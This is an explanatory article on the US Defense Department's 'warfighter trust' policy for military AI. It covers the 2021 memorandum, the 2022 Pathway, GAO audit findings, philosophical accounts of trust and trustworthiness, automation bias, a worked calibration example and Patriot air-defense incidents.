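# Trusted and trustworthy military AI: how training, certification and review shape operators' trust

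## What "warfighter trust" means and where the idea comes from

"Warfighter trust" is the US Defense Department's term for the willingness of its people to depend on artificial intelligence (AI) in military work. In American usage, a warfighter is anyone who fights or directly supports fighting, so the term includes both a soldier launching a drone and an intelligence analyst at a desk. The department made this trust an official aim in May 2021, and in the same sentence it set a separate aim of having AI that deserves the trust. It has since pursued both aims with the same tools, mainly education, testing and monitoring.

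### Three kinds of military AI

By February 2026, US defense officials had counted 378 separate uses of AI in their department, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three kinds of system show most clearly what is at stake when a person depends on AI.

Decision-support systems recommend or rank options for a person to accept or reject. The standard American example is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Its software detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and flags abnormal activity for analysts. An analyst who sees a box around a truck still has to decide whether it is a truck and whether it matters. Palantir Technologies builds the current version, the Maven Smart System. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*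 (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control and for combining intelligence.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area after launch, searches for signals from air-defense radars and dives into a radar it detects. The Pentagon regulates such weapons through a separate rule, Directive 3000.09.

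Generative assistants write and summarize text on request. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the example of a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time but that the assistant could draft in five, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. By Michael's count, the number of users rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, in a workforce of about 3.5 million. These figures don't show how much staff trust the assistants, because people also use tools for other reasons. Another official recalled telling a short-staffed team that had to write a report to use GenAI.mil and do the best it could.

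An operator's chance of catching a mistake varies widely among these systems. The analyst can look at the truck again, and the staff officer can check the draft against its source documents, if there is time. Whoever launches a Harpy has to make every judgment before launch, based on what the weapon is likely to do in that area on that day.

### Who has to trust the systems

The Pentagon wants the trust of several groups. Commanders decide whether to use a system and answer for the result. Military lawyers advise whether an attack based on its output would be lawful. Allies may have to share data and fight alongside it, and the public pays for it and bears some of the political consequences. In mid-2026 CDAO described its aim as a decision advantage built on the full confidence of warfighters and allies. Some allies had already made their own commitments by then. Lieber Institute's *Responsible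 AI Symposium* places the American approach beside a NATO strategy of October 2021 and a British policy of June 2022.

A lawyer or program manager can spend days with a test report, but an operator usually has only the screen, some training and perhaps a manual, and may have to act within minutes. The operator of a decision-support system also decides whether to act on its output or override it, so misplaced trust can do harm even if everyone further up the chain has been careful.

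### The 2021 memorandum

US policy on military AI began with ethics, and trust came in later. Congress had directed the Defense Department to develop ethical and legal policies for AI, and the department adopted five principles in February 2020. CDAO's *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022) describes it as the first military in the world to adopt such principles. They call for AI to be responsible (people use judgment in employing it and remain responsible for what it does), equitable (the department works to minimize unintended bias), traceable (the relevant staff understand the technology and how its makers developed it), reliable (each system has defined uses and is tested within them) and governable (people can switch off a system that misbehaves).

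None of the five mentions trust. "Reliable" and "governable" mostly describe the machine, while "traceable" is about what people know of it. A reader could take them as a rough description of a system worth depending on, but they don't show whether troops would actually depend on it.

*Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021) introduced warfighter trust as the second of six "foundational tenets" for putting the department's five AI principles into practice. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued the memorandum on May 26, 2021, and reaffirmed the principles in it. The other five tenets cover governance, the buying and upkeep of AI products, the validation of requirements, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce.

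Hicks's wording for it is compact. The department is to ensure warfighter trust by providing education and training and by establishing a framework for testing and evaluation, verification and validation, which together mean checking that a system meets its specification, meets the real need and performs under realistic conditions. The framework is to include three things:

- Real-time monitoring, which means watching how the system performs while people are using it, and not only in trials beforehand.
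- Algorithm confidence metrics, which are numbers that the software attaches to its own outputs, such as a score of 70 percent for "truck". A score like that helps an operator only if labels with that score turn out to be right about seven times in ten.
- User feedback, which carries operators' experience back to the people who maintain the system.

In the memorandum's words, the purpose of these measures is "trusted and trustworthy" AI capabilities. The phrase joins two aims, and the tenet does not specify which measures serve which aim. Training changes the operator but not the software. Testing that exposes a fault and leads to a repair improves the software, but it gives operators no new reason to trust the system unless they hear about it. Monitoring can serve either aim, depending on whether the results go to an engineer or to the operator.

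The Department of Defense's own summary, in a news item the following week, did not settle the point. It described the tenet as a matter of "fidelity in the AI capability and its use", which suggests that trust is mainly about the quality of the system. But the memorandum's opening verb is *ensure*, which implies that an institution can produce trust. If training could produce trust whatever the test results were, an operator's trust would be no evidence that the system works.

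### The 2022 Pathway and its orders

Hicks gave a working council drawn from across the department 150 days, until late October 2021, to turn the tenets into a plan with actions, metrics and timelines. She signed the result, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022, about eight months late.

The Pathway names trust as the "desired end state" of responsible AI. For the warfighter trust tenet, it sets the more careful goal of "justified confidence", which means that operators should become familiar and proficient with the technology to a common standard and base their confidence on that and on test evidence. The word "justified" rules out confidence that comes from good marketing or a commander's enthusiasm. Familiarity is a less certain basis than it sounds, though, because operators who have watched a system fail in fog learn when to doubt it, while those who have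 only seen it succeed in easy exercises may learn to stop checking.

According to GAO's summary of the Pathway, responsible AI fosters trust and accuracy, which helps overcome uncertainty and hesitancy and so speeds up adoption. Officials similarly told the auditors that the job of CDAO's Responsible AI Division is to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. In both accounts, hesitancy is the obstacle. Hesitancy is harmful when it keeps a sound system from being used, but useful when the system is unsound, and a policy that measured its success by adoption could not distinguish between these cases.

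Under the second tenet, the Pathway called for a testing framework with a supporting toolkit. Vendors were to provide training and manuals before fielding, when a system enters operational use. Systems were to give operators status feedback so that they could tell, for instance, that a sensor had failed. Operators were also to have ways of reporting changes in a system's behavior.

That last item addresses a difference between AI and equipment such as a rifle, which works in winter if it worked in spring. Image-recognition software that was accurate over bare ground may do worse over snow or after a vendor update, and the operator may well be the first to notice.

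The vendor's role deserves more suspicion. A vendor knows its product best and is the natural author of the manual, but it also has a commercial interest in the product's use. Operators who learn a system from its seller become familiar with it but get no independent evidence that it works. A service also cannot tell its operators what the vendor has not disclosed, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the GAO review, reports that the Air Force told GAO's auditors that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

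The Pathway assigned 64 "lines of effort", covering all the tenets, to named offices. GAO describes the arrangement as federated. CDAO issues guidance and policy, provides central services such as training, and produced the toolkit. In 2022 it took over from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Hicks had put in charge of coordination. The "components" (the military services, the defense agencies and similar bodies) carry out the work and must find the people and resources themselves. The warfighter trust measures an operator sees therefore depend heavily on his or her service.

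### Where the policy stands in late 2026

The Pathway formally remains in force. In its October 2026 review, GAO treats it as the document that assigns responsibilities, even though the department put speed first in its January 2026 AI strategy. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026), which summarizes the GAO review, reports that CDAO's records for April 2026 showed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished. Among the first tasks the department completed was appointing a responsible AI lead in each component. The count gives this administrative step the same weight as a working testing framework, so it is a poor measure of what has reached operators.

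GAO's survey of individual systems comes closer to that. In the summer of 2025, the auditors asked ten components about one AI use each. Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. Four reported that no requirements for their system matched the responsible AI tenets. GAO cautions that these ten cases do not represent all 378. Still, Hicks had written real-time monitoring into the tenet four years earlier, and CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a web page live in December 2025, said that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it aligns with the ethical principles. It is hard to see how the department could know that about a system with no requirements that match the tenets.

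The offices behind the policy have meanwhile shrunk or moved. The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. By February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts, which include an AI ethicist, and CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The restructuring followed an August 2025 order that moved CDAO from directly under the deputy secretary to under the research and engineering under secretary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the stated purpose was to carry out a White House directive to drive AI adoption. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the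 division's staffing, and the department agreed to both.

On November 13, 2026, the department, now also called the Department of War, renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programs continue without interruption, according to the announcement in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Less is now public about who runs them. Vincent found that the office's new website named only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven program. This matters for warfighter trust because an operator who reports that a system has started behaving oddly needs to reach someone with the authority to act.

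The toolkit has fared better and was still online in August 2026. CDAO issued it inside the department in September 2023 and released an interactive public version that November, as MeriTalk reported. A version for generative AI followed in December 2024. The toolkit guides program managers, developers, buyers, lawyers and end users through a joint assessment of a system's risks at each stage of its life. In August 2026 it was still tied to the ethical principles, though CDAO had replaced "rai", for responsible AI, with "aia" in its web address. It runs on networks at the department's impact levels 2 and 5, which handle public data and sensitive but unclassified data. The Marine Corps told GAO that responsible AI tools were not available to it in the classified environment.

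## Trust and trustworthiness: two different properties

In Hicks's phrase "trusted and trustworthy," "trusted" describes soldiers' attitude toward a system, which an observer could learn by questioning and watching them, without examining the software. "Trustworthy" describes the system itself and the organization that builds, tests and maintains it. An analyst can trust image-recognition software that mislabels one truck in three, or distrust software that is nearly always right.

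### Trust, reliance, confidence and reliability

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control that party. Trust is needed only when the person has something to lose. Because trust is the willingness to take a risk, it can exist before anyone takes one.

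Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three characteristics that the truster sees in the other party. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant technician may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do the truster good for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster accepts. Trust also depends on the truster, since some people trust strangers more readily than others do. Because all three characteristics in the model are perceptions, a swindler who seems skilled, kind and principled will win a good deal of trust without deserving it.

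Lee and See adapted the idea to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Operators base this attitude on information about performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended). Purpose replaces benevolence in this scheme, which attributes good intentions to the designers rather than the machine.

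Trust can be defined as an attitude or as a willingness, and the two differ slightly. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, reconciles the definitions by having the person weigh the attitude against the perceived risk. For example, an analyst may think equally well of the software when counting trucks in a depot and when choosing one to bomb, but be willing to rely on it only for the count.

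Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior, but other factors also intervene. An operator who trusts a system may not have time to switch it on, and one who does not trust it may follow its advice because they are exhausted or under orders. The number of recommendations operators accept therefore measures reliance and is only indirect evidence of trust.

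"Confidence" has several meanings in this field. Mayer and colleagues cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who says people are confident when they consider no alternative, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. They trust when they see that they might be let down and go ahead anyway. By these definitions, an operator who never thinks of overriding the machine has confidence in it, but would do better to trust it, knowing that it might fail. Engineers speak of confidence in a particular claim. Thompson's master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (2021), quotes an international standard that defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. The Pentagon's "justified confidence" is closer to this usage, because evidence can support or refute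 a claim such as "finds 95 of 100 trucks in clear daylight".

Reliability, finally, is how consistently the machine does what it should. It is a large part of trustworthiness but not all of it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) compares two classifiers that are each right half the time on a two-way choice. One guesses at random. The other is right more often on some kinds of input than on others, and an explanation of its behavior shows the user which, so only that classifier is useful. Similarly, if military software were nearly always right over desert and nearly always wrong over snow, its average score would be poor, but an analyst who knew the pattern could still depend on it over desert.

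### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and Miller define a "contract" as any explicit or implicit statement of what an AI model should do in a given context, and they call a model trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Calling a system trustworthy is therefore incomplete without saying what it should do. For example, a drone may be trustworthy at reaching a set of coordinates but not at distinguishing an ambulance from an army truck.

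According to the philosopher Onora O'Neill in *How to trust intelligently* (2013), trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. This test also covers the people behind the machine. Honesty is hard to apply to a targeting algorithm, but it is easy to apply to a vendor that knows of a fault and leaves it out of the manual.

Jacovi and Miller describe trust and trustworthiness as "entirely disentangled", since either can exist without the other. They connect the two with a causal test. A user's trust is warranted if changing only the system's capability would change that trust too, and unwarranted otherwise.

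Their example is a user who trusts a model because its screen looks good. Well-funded projects tend to have polished screens and capable models, so this user will often be right. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the screen would look the same and the user would still trust it. By this test, trust can be unwarranted even when the system is trustworthy. Such trust does no harm while the system stays good, but a software update could make the system worse.

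Users can gain warranted trust in a system from its reasoning, if they understand how it really reaches its outputs and the method matches their own idea of sound reasoning. They can also gain it from the system's behavior, as shown by test results, records from actual use or an expert's opinion. Evidence about behavior is only as good as the evaluation that produced it, so tests in good weather with a cooperative "enemy" are weak evidence of how the system will perform in battle. The same causal test also applies to secondhand trust. A private who trusts a drone on a sergeant's word has warranted trust if the sergeant would have spoken differently about a worse drone, but not if the sergeant was just repeating a briefing.

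### What soldiers need to know about an autonomous weapon

In slides titled *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Heather Roff and David Danks argue that soldiers need two kinds of trust, whereas the definitions so far treat trust as one attitude with better or worse grounds. "Thin" trust rests on knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, and it is enough for a rifle or a vehicle. "Thick" trust rests on knowing why someone acts, and soldiers need it toward one another because no training can cover every situation. For example, a soldier who knows that her sergeant puts the wounded first can guess what he will do when a bridge is gone, even though the unit never rehearsed it.

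Roff and Danks discuss weapons that respond to shifts in context and plan beyond the immediate goal. They think such weapons will probably arrive in the near future, and the Harpy drone would not qualify. Such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar setting, which undermines thin trust. Soldiers are also unlikely to know why it acts as it does, so they have no basis for thick trust either. The paradoxical conclusion in the slides is that more autonomy means less trust.

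Their later article, *Trust but Verify* (2018), argues that warfighters need a deeper, interpersonal trust based on the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions, and that current ways of buying, training with and deploying weapons give them no way to develop it. The slides propose three remedies, which may all be needed together: a specialist handler, like a military dog's; training the weapon with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions; and a new development and acquisition process through which everyone involved comes to understand the weapon.

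*What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card produced with the defense research laboratory Dstl, summarizes the same article and lists the changes as better operator training, transparent design and continuous evaluation. It connects each to a requirement in the British defense ministry's 2024 policy on dependable AI. The card's list is easier to write into a policy, but it leaves out the long acquaintance that a handler or a unit would have with one system. Such acquaintance is less dependable with an AI system than with a dog, because a software update can make a handler's experience out of date overnight.

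### Can anyone trust a machine?

An obvious objection to Roff and Danks's "interpersonal" trust is that soldiers can rely on a weapon but cannot trust it, because it is not a person, has no reasons of its own and wishes nobody well. The philosopher Annette Baier supplied the basis for this objection in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), where she describes trusting people as relying on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbors set their clocks by his regular walks. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Similarly, people who no longer trust the local shop after a poisoning may still buy food there because they have no choice.

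Other writers have applied similar reasoning to machines. Thompson follows Ryan (2020), who argued that an AI can be competent but never loyal or kind, because its decisions do not matter to it. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, holds that coding restrictions keep autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents. Devitt (2018) suggests that it may be better to speak of human reliance on such systems, as a measure of risk aversion, than of trust.

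One reply is that the good will comes from the people responsible for the machine. Jacovi and Miller chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. A company that assures soldiers a weapon can recognize a surrender, knowing that it often fails to, has betrayed them in Baier's full sense.

Roff and Danks could also reply that soldiers need a way to predict the weapon's behavior in a situation nobody has tested, since their slides already grant that these weapons lack human beliefs, desires and reasons. In an interview with the magazine Increment, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gave the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it would move or whom it would classify as hostile. Danks said that people need to know what the system prioritizes. A weapon can have priorities in this sense without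 having an inner life. For instance, it may hold its fire unless the match is very close, even if that means missing real targets.

The objection is right that "interpersonal" claims too much, and soldiers who came to think of a weapon as a loyal comrade would be making a mistake. But calling the attitude "reliance" does not help the soldier outside the room predict what the robot will do, which was the difficulty Roff and Danks raised. That difficulty is greatest for weapons that learn, since a system may learn different priorities from the ones its designers intended.

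A stronger objection to their claim is that a force can keep a weapon out of situations in which nobody can predict its behavior. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an article on the ethics of such weapons, argues that unreliability affects how, when and where a force may use them but does not support a blanket conclusion against them. Danks himself wanted a person able to judge the system and its surroundings to make a go/no-go decision before each mission. Governments negotiating over these weapons have also preferred limits of this kind. McFarland (2022) found in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems* that they discuss control and almost never the idea of relying on trust.

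Thin trust may be enough inside such limits. But the force then loses some of the adaptability it wanted from the weapon, so Roff and Danks's argument remains strong wherever commanders intend to use these systems in unfamiliar conditions.

### How trust can change while the system stays the same

The distinction between trust and trustworthiness matters in practice because, as several experiments show, trust does not always follow evidence about the machine. Jacovi and Miller cite research in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Lee and See report a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. In another study they report, customers in Finland, Sweden and Iceland judged designs for an online service. All of them trusted a simple design, but when they judged the same complex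 design, the Finns were the most wary and the Icelanders the most trusting.

In a thesis, Marine Corps captain Thompson organized such influences into a theory that divides the sources of trust into rational, affective and normative ones. Thompson's example is an American football quarterback, who trusts his linemen rationally because they have practiced blocking and are strong enough to do it, affectively because he believes they want to keep him unhurt, and normatively because linemen have a duty to their team to block. An AI system can satisfy only the rational kind. Thompson's rational trust factors are therefore how well the system performs, what tasks it has been assigned, and how much of both the user can see. Human-like features and attentive, responsive behavior affect users' feelings instead. Thompson argues that when users cannot see how well a system performs, they unconsciously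 substitute the easier question of how it makes them feel.

Thompson's thesis explores how to degrade an adversary's teams of people and AI. An enemy who trusts a compromised system will rely on it in planning and be surprised when it fails. Distrust of a good system will lead the enemy to waste time investigating it. Thompson suggests creating this distrust by putting a decoy aircraft on a runway where enemy satellites will photograph it, hiding it, and then announcing that the real aircraft is refueling in another country. After a few repetitions, the enemy's analysts may doubt their image-recognition software even though nobody has tampered with it.

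Thompson acknowledges testing none of this and reasons from earlier studies, very few of which used military participants. The thesis's division also needs qualifying, as its own examples suggest. The decoy plants false evidence about performance, which is a rational factor. Thompson also notes that a deceiver could emphasize an AI's real successes in testing to keep an enemy trusting a model with a hidden flaw. Operators who see only selected test results can therefore develop unwarranted trust for reasons that seem rational.

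There is a case for a force using the same methods on its own soldiers. Armed forces have always shaped soldiers' feelings through drill, uniforms and unit loyalty. Thompson accepts that affective features can usefully reinforce trust when performance is also visible, and observes that an eerie-looking machine can put people off for no good reason. If soldiers avoid a reliable bomb-disposal robot because it looks eerie, changing its appearance brings their trust closer to how trustworthy the robot is, and may keep them from doing the job by hand.

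Design features that raise trust become a problem when they take the place of evidence that the system deserves it. Soldiers often cannot refuse the equipment they are given, and they and any civilians nearby bear the consequences of its faults. A friendly voice that discourages operators from questioning the system also weakens their check on bad strikes. Baier suggests that proper trust should survive both parties knowing what it rests on. Suppose the force told its operators, "We gave the system this voice because people question it less." Trust that depended on the voice would probably collapse. A clearer display of sensor faults would pass Baier's test, since soldiers who learned the reason for it would have no cause to trust the system less.

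By this standard, armed forces may remove irrational obstacles to trust and present true evidence attractively, but they may not raise trust by means that would work equally well for a bad system. A force that did so would put its own operators in the condition Thompson recommends inflicting on an enemy.

### The argument for building trust

Military writers often treat trust as something to build because they think AI is useless without it. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an article on the politics of trust in military robotics and AI, describes the belief that defense personnel must trust these technologies to be willing to use them. Thompson gives a version based on speed: a user without trust will either monitor the AI so closely that the time saved is lost, or stop using it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

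1. AI gives a force an advantage only if operators act on its outputs without redoing the work.
2. Operators who do not trust a system will redo the work or stop using the system.
3. A force should secure whatever its advantage depends on.
4. A force can raise its operators' trust.
5. Therefore, a force should build its operators' trust.

The first premise holds for missile defense, where operators have no time to check the system's output, but not for many slower tasks. For example, a staff officer who checks every figure in a machine-drafted report may still finish days early.

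The second premise describes a real tendency. According to Lee and See, people mostly rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't, though trust doesn't completely determine reliance. Thompson acknowledges that an order can make people use a system they don't trust, but they may not use it well. The military evidence is thin. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) described the subject as significantly under-researched, though it judged trust among armed forces to be underdeveloped and called for long-term engagement to close the "trust gaps". A survey of soldiers cannot show that the systems deserve more trust than they get.

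The argument fails at the third premise. The advantage depends on the system being right as well as on trust, and trusting a system that is wrong can be worse than not trusting it at all. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The four premises would have given the ship's owners no reason to do anything except encourage the crew's trust.

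As for the fourth premise, a force clearly has some influence over its operators' trust, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may not be able to simply decide to trust without any evidence of trustworthiness. If so, an order to trust the new system would produce only obedience, or a show of trust for the commander's benefit.

To be sound, the argument needs the further premise that the system is trustworthy for the task in question. It then supports the narrower conclusion that when operators distrust a system that has proved trustworthy, the force should show them the evidence. It does not support a campaign to build trust before testing has finished.

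### Aiming at trustworthiness instead

In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argued that more trust is not an intelligent aim, because trustworthiness matters first, and then people's ability to judge it. She pointed out that the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff did not lack trust. In a lecture on auditing, Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she added that nobody can obtain trust directly, since the other party gives or withholds it.

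AI researchers largely accept this order of priority. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review by Benk and colleagues, reports that research suggests trust should be grounded in the AI's trustworthiness. The advice also appeals to a defense ministry for a practical reason, because engineers can repair a fault once they find it, while a ministry that tries to manage its soldiers' attitudes has to guess what influences them.

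It is less certain that trust would then follow. According to Jacovi and Miller, a trustworthy model does not necessarily gain trust, and Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits. O'Neill's proposal needs a second step, in which operators get evidence they can understand and question. In her lecture, she says a well-conducted audit provides such evidence by revealing trustworthiness or the lack of it, which gives people reasons to grant or refuse trust.

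Evidence cannot entirely remove the need for trust. A lecture text published by the University of Cambridge argues that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete, and that every elaborate system of checks ultimately depends on trust. An operator who reads a test report still has to trust the testers. This is better than trusting a salesperson, provided the testers are free to report a failure and lose nothing by doing so.

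### Decisions in which trust is a poor target

O'Neill's proposal still assumes that someone can determine how trustworthy a system is. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this assumption makes no sense for many decisions. They accept trust calibration, the attempt to match people's trust to what a system deserves, for "small-world" problems, in which the possible states and outcomes are known or at least knowable. But they criticize its use in "large-world" problems, in which people may not know all the options or even be sure of their own goals.

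They illustrate this with a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was trustworthy on the question it answered, and the hiker's trust matched its accuracy, but nobody had asked whether the hiker should be looking for the shortest path. Waiting, turning back or calling a more experienced hiker might each have been better.

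According to Benk and Sokol, calibration assumes that there is a correct answer against which to judge the AI, that this standard doesn't change, and that the goals and options are already settled. All three assumptions can fail. An AI tool can even change the standard by influencing what its user believes or wants. Benk and Sokol think AI should also help people at higher levels, by helping them choose a strategy (delegating to a machine is only one) and work out the goals and alternatives.

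Much military work is of the large-world kind. A later photograph or a patrol could confirm whether the object in a photograph is a truck. But the decision whether to attack a bridge tonight depends on what the enemy will do next, what the campaign is for and how the population will react, and nobody will ever learn how the other choice would have turned out. Software that ranks courses of action for a commander is therefore much harder to call trustworthy than software that labels trucks. Danks expected AI in planning, tactics and surveillance to change warfare more than "legions of killer robots" would.

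Benk and Sokol support their alternative with an argument and a thought experiment, but they do not test it. They concede that judging decisions by their process is difficult because people naturally look at the result. The injured hiker, for example, would find little comfort in hearing that the decision procedure was sound. They also say that trust is still relevant, because large decisions contain smaller ones. The commander deciding about the bridge still needs to know whether the vehicles crossing it are tanks or buses. The software can be right or wrong about that, and the commander's trust in it can be warranted or not.

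## Calibrated trust: too much, too little and how to measure it

Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's trustworthiness across tasks and conditions. For example, a commander who uses recognition software to tell whether tanks or buses are crossing a bridge should match their trust to the software's accuracy with vehicles on that road and in that weather. An operator who trusts a system too much at night and too little during the day is poorly calibrated, even if their trust is right on average.

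Calibrating trust is different from increasing it. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for testers of military systems, argues that maximizing trust would lead to overtrust. It says testers should measure both trust and trustworthiness.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Overtrust mostly takes the form of automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, as when an analyst skips a photograph on which the software has drawn no boxes. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for instance by accepting the label "rocket launcher" on a farm trailer. Whole organizations can make such errors. The UK Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful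 prosecution of 736 branch managers, because officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were stealing than that the software was wrong.

Undertrust mostly takes the form of algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes this as rejecting an algorithm's recommendation in favor of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. The paper observes that automation bias gets more attention, partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An air-defense crew that ignores a true warning may cause as many deaths as a crew that fires on a false warning, but it will probably face less scrutiny.

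The same person can trust a system too much and then too little. Razin and Alexander describe people who expect near perfection from a machine and are unforgiving of its errors. Such a person may check nothing until the first visible mistake and then refuse to use the system. But seeing a mistake does not always end overtrust. In experiments Razin and Alexander cite, people followed robots out of buildings in simulated emergencies after watching the same robots make errors that could have killed someone.

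### A worked example

Suppose a classifier that sorts vehicles into military and civilian is right 95 percent of the time in clear conditions and 60 percent of the time when an enemy jams its sensors. An operator working alone is right 80 percent of the time in both conditions. The operator can accept every output, ignore every output, or accept outputs only in clear conditions.

If conditions are clear 70 percent of the time, an operator who always relies on the classifier is right in 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 percent of cases. The other figures are calculated the same way.

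| Operator's policy | Clear 70% of the time | Clear 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always rely on the classifier | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| Never rely on it | 80% | 80% |
| Rely on it only when clear | 90.5% | 84.5% |

Blanket trust does 4.5 percentage points better than working alone in the first setting and 9.5 points worse in the second, though the classifier and the operator's attitude are the same in both. The two approaches do equally well when conditions are clear about 57 percent of the time. A unit that rightly learned to trust the classifier on a quiet training range could therefore do harm by keeping that habit in a war.

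Relying on the classifier only when conditions are clear is the best policy in both settings, but it depends on the operator knowing when jamming has begun. If the operator misses half of the jamming and accepts the classifier's outputs during that half, the figures in the bottom row fall to 87.5 and 77.5 percent, and switching the classifier off would be better in the second setting. A reliable jamming warning would add seven percentage points there, far more than a slightly better classifier could.

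Sometimes nobody has told the operator which conditions make a system less reliable. In 1991, an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot air-defense battery failed to engage it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents and software, explains that the Patriot's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Unless the crew knew that running time affected tracking, it had no reason to trust the system less as the hours passed.

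The example also weights all mistakes equally. A force that would rather miss three tanks than hit one bus would have to weight them differently, which might change the best policy.

### How high accuracy can weaken checking

Better software may not reduce automation bias. Research has consistently found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues (2026) quote.

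The likely reason is that checking a reliable system rarely turns up a mistake. An operator who checks every output will soon find an error if the system is wrong once in ten times, but may find none for weeks if it is wrong once in a thousand. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, much of that time for the US Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that long periods of successful operation make operators complacent and that expecting them to stay highly vigilant throughout is unrealistic. An Army general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

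Too much trust can cancel out the benefit of a more accurate system. If a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its operator catches four in five mistakes, 2 percent of all outputs are mistakes that get through. If an improved version is wrong only 2 percent of the time but the operator stops checking, the same 2 percent get through. If jamming then raises the error rate to 40 percent, all of those mistakes get through, compared with 8 percent of outputs if the operator had kept catching four in five.

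More accurate software is still worth having, because an operator who kept catching half of the improved version's mistakes would let errors through in only 1 percent of cases. But a force that buys a more accurate system cannot assume that its operators will keep catching errors at the old rate.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, where there was much more to confuse it. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, with a success rate that outside scientists disputed. In Hawley's view, the Army then came to trust it too much. He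 wrote a warning in 1992, but it had no effect.

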